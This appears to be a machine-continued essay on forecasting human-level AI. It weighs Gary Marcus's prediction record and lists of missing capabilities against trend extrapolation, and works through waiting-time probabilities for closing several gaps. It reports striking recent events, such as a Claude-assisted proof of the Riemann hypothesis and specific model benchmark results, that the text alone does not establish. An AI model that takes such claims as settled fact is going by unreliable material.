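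Marcus's predictions for one year ahead have a good record. He forecast in *Review of past predictions* that human-level AI would not arrive in 2025 and that no single system would solve more than four of the ten tasks that year. A year later, in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, he reported that by his own count 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions for 2025 were correct. Jessica Taylor, in *2025 in AI predictions*, also graded the prediction about the tasks as correct. She thought AI could perhaps pass the reading test, but not four of the ten tasks.

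Marcus's *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (September 2026) put the number of solved tasks at "approximately zero". That now looks too low. One task is to learn almost any new video game within hours, and GPT-6 Astra learned the ARC-AGI-3 games faster than most people that month. Another is to turn proofs into checkable form. A strict judge could still count both as unsolved, since the ARC games are very simple and the bet requires success on 20 out of 20 mathematics papers.

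Marcus also correctly predicted, in 2024, that methods based on checking would help mathematics more than other fields. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old problem about prime numbers, and that a computer has verified the proof. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called the result amazing but pointed out that Alpöge had guided the work for months. Alpöge and Claude also relied on Lean, a program that checks proofs, and on a library of more than two million lines of mathematics written for it. Most of the evidence on paid work and research tasks also supports Marcus's prediction.

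His judgments about the direction of the field have been less reliable. In the letter to Musk, he wrote that AI's trouble with reasoning, language and common sense had "scarcely changed" in about five years. ChatGPT came out six months later. In his predictions for 2026, he wrote that agents had turned out to be unreliable and that many people would agree scaling had reached diminishing returns. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose steeply during 2026. Predicting that human-level AI won't arrive by next year is usually safe, but being right about that is weak evidence of whether the gaps are closing.

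### Why a list does not give a date

Suppose four gaps remain, and each takes 20 years to close on average. Suppose also that a gap has the same chance of closing every year, about 5 percent, however long people have already waited. The waiting time then follows what statisticians call an exponential distribution. The time until all four have closed depends on how they are connected:

| How the gaps close | Average wait for all four | Chance that all four close within 20 years |
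|---|---|---|
| One after another | 80 years | 2% |
| In parallel and independently | about 42 years | 16% |
| All through one discovery | 20 years | 63% |

In the first row, work on each gap can start only when the previous one has closed, so the average total is 4 × 20 = 80 years. In the second row, researchers work on all four gaps at once. The first closes after an average of 20/4 = 5 years, the next takes another 20/3 ≈ 6.7 years, the third another 10, and the last another 20, which adds up to about 42. A single gap has a 63 percent chance of closing within 20 years (1 − e^−1 ≈ 0.63), and four independent gaps have a 16 percent chance of all closing in that time (0.63^4 ≈ 0.16). If one discovery closes all four, the chance is again 63 percent.

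So people can agree on the list and on how hard each item is, and still disagree by a factor of four about the average wait. The actual date is even less certain. In the third row, where the average wait is 20 years, there is a 10 percent chance that the discovery comes within about 2 years and a 10 percent chance that it takes more than 46. These odds would apply only if we knew the average was 20 years, and nobody does.

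After 2019, progress on many of the items was closest to the third row. Scaling was a shared cause of progress on everyday facts, language, and learning from a prompt, and reinforcement learning on long reasoning then helped with programming, mathematics, planning, and calculations about cause and effect. Anyone who had added up separate waiting times for these would have expected them to take much longer than they did.

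The remaining gaps may not close as quickly as the others did. Continual learning and judging physics from video are still open after years of scaling and reinforcement learning, which suggests that they are harder or need a different approach. But a single development could still close them all, such as AI that can do AI research by itself.

Dividing an event into steps also distorts people's intuitive estimates of its probability. In a 1973 experiment by the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel, most people preferred to bet on drawing a red marble seven times in a row from a bag with 90 percent red marbles than on drawing one once from a bag with 50 percent. The first bet is slightly worse, since 0.9^7 ≈ 0.48. People tend to overestimate the chance of completing a long chain of likely steps, which would make a plan for closing ten gaps look too promising.

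Listing the ways something could happen can make it seem more likely. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler reported in 1994 that people put the share of deaths from natural causes at 58 percent on average. When another group estimated heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the answers added up to 73 percent. Similarly, a reader who sees ten separate obstacles to human-level AI may think failure more likely than a reader who only considers whether researchers will get stuck.

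Multiplying the probabilities of closing each gap avoids relying on intuition, but it only works if the forecaster accounts for connections between the gaps. Someone who gives each of four gaps a 60 percent chance of closing by 2040 might multiply these and get a 13 percent chance that all four close. But if a single discovery would close all four, that chance is 60 percent.

### What the lists were good for

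A list can be useful without predicting a date. Someone who read Marcus in 2018 would have known not to rely on an image system in unfamiliar conditions, and would have been right for years. Lists also give researchers problems to work on. Chollet's ARC puzzles led competition teams to develop ways of training a network on each puzzle's own examples.

Lists are awkward to grade as forecasts because they can influence research. A critic who expects a weakness to last may turn out wrong because researchers took the criticism seriously and fixed it. It is hard to say how often this happened, because OpenAI and DeepSeek had plenty of commercial reasons to improve reasoning, whether or not anyone had listed it.

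The lists also help guard against the view that scaling up existing methods was bound to be enough. For example, scaling alone did little to improve performance on the first ARC puzzles. It was a mistake to conclude from a list that human-level AI must be far away, but McCarthy and Russell both avoided it.

### Lists written after 2020

Newer lists are shorter and put more emphasis on memory. Demis Hassabis's list from January 2026 has only one or two breakthroughs, and continual learning is a candidate for one of them. Language and common sense, which were prominent on the old lists, no longer seem to be the main obstacles.

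A shorter list reduces the uncertainty about the date only slightly. Even with only two gaps, each taking 20 years to close on average, the average wait is 20 years if they share one cause, 30 if they are independent, and 40 if they must be closed one after another.

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues turned a list into a score in *A Definition of AGI* (October 2025). They compared AI with a well-educated adult in ten areas taken from psychologists' research on human abilities, such as knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and visual processing, each worth 10 percent of the total. GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5 a little under 60. Both scored zero for storing new long-term memories, which is close to what others call continual learning.

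The score makes progress much easier to check than the old lists did. But its equal weights are a weakness, since a system could score 90 percent without being able to remember anything from one day to the next. An employer would probably find such a system less than 90 percent as useful as a human employee.

Some researchers still estimate when the missing breakthroughs will arrive. In Taylor's collection, Ilya Sutskever estimates that AI will be able to learn as well as a person in five to twenty years. The upper limit of his range is four times the lower one, while McCarthy's upper limit was a hundred times his lower one. Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's head of research, thinks the fundamental ideas are already there, according to the same collection. He expects people in 2035 to see no major new trends beyond language models, scaling, reasoning, and the use of images and sound.

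Brooks made five new predictions for the years up to 2036. He expects the hands of deployed robots to remain "pathetic" compared with human hands. He also expects researchers to find several possible successors to today's artificial neurons, but no clear winner. If Hassabis is right that a breakthrough is needed and Brooks is right about how slowly new designs take over, human-level AI is a long way off, unless the breakthrough works with existing networks.

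### Extrapolating trends instead

The main alternative to listing gaps is to measure progress and assume it will continue. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who relies on trends in computing power, bet in 2002 that a computer would pass a strict version of the Turing test by 2029. The bet is still open, but models have already passed a five-minute version of the test, so his date looks much more plausible now than it did to most critics of deep learning in 2018.

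METR's time horizons allow a more exact check. In January 2026, Cotra predicted the best model's time horizon at the end of the year, meaning the length of software task it could finish half the time. The long-run trend pointed to slightly less than 20 hours. Cotra's median was 24 hours, with a 60 percent chance of between 15 and 40. Within weeks METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and GPT-6 Astra later reached about a work week. With five months of the year left, Cotra's *Hurtling through 2026* judged the forecast too conservative. Extrapolation underestimated progress, but it came much closer than a list could have, since a list gives no number.

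Forecasters who expect very fast progress have made plenty of mistakes too. Taylor found that most of the forecasts about 2025 had overestimated AI, and noted that people who make striking short-term predictions are more likely to be optimists. One forecaster gave a 60 percent chance that an OpenAI reasoning model would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. None did, though the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, was solved less than eleven months after the deadline. Taylor herself had underestimated how well reasoning models would handle a word puzzle.

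The 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, used trends in computing power and algorithms to argue that human-level AI was plausible by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* grades eight of its main predictions. It rates three as on track, two as open, two as too early to judge, and one as clearly wrong, the prediction that openly available models would fade. For comparison, the annual State of AI Report has graded 69 of its own year-ahead forecasts since 2018, counting 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses. This record suggests that one should expect a forecaster who follows the field closely to be right about half the time.

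To predict when human-level AI will arrive, a forecaster extending a trend also needs to know what point on it would count as human-level. Nobody knows what time horizon that would be, and METR's horizons don't measure whether a model improves over a year in the same job. Lists can help by naming abilities that the trend leaves out.

Expert opinion has followed recent results closely. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* reports that many experts came to expect a longer wait for AGI during 2025, then changed their minds again within months. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, the author puts the chance that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028 at just under 30 percent, up from about 15 percent.

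Dwarkesh Patel, who in 2025 had stressed AI's lack of continual learning, made a similar change. Earlier in 2026, he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. AI's rapid progress in mathematics was a major reason.

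Two weeks later, in a debate that Patel published, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation. He gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. In 2025, he had given about a 30 percent chance that AI would automate all remote work within ten years, so his view seems to have changed much less than Patel's.

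Patel's forecast depends on whether mathematics is a good guide to other work. Mathematical results are unusually easy to check, and Marcus thinks the methods may not carry over to fields such as biology and business. AI research is in between. A computer can measure whether a new training method lowers the error, but choosing which methods are worth a large experiment takes judgment.
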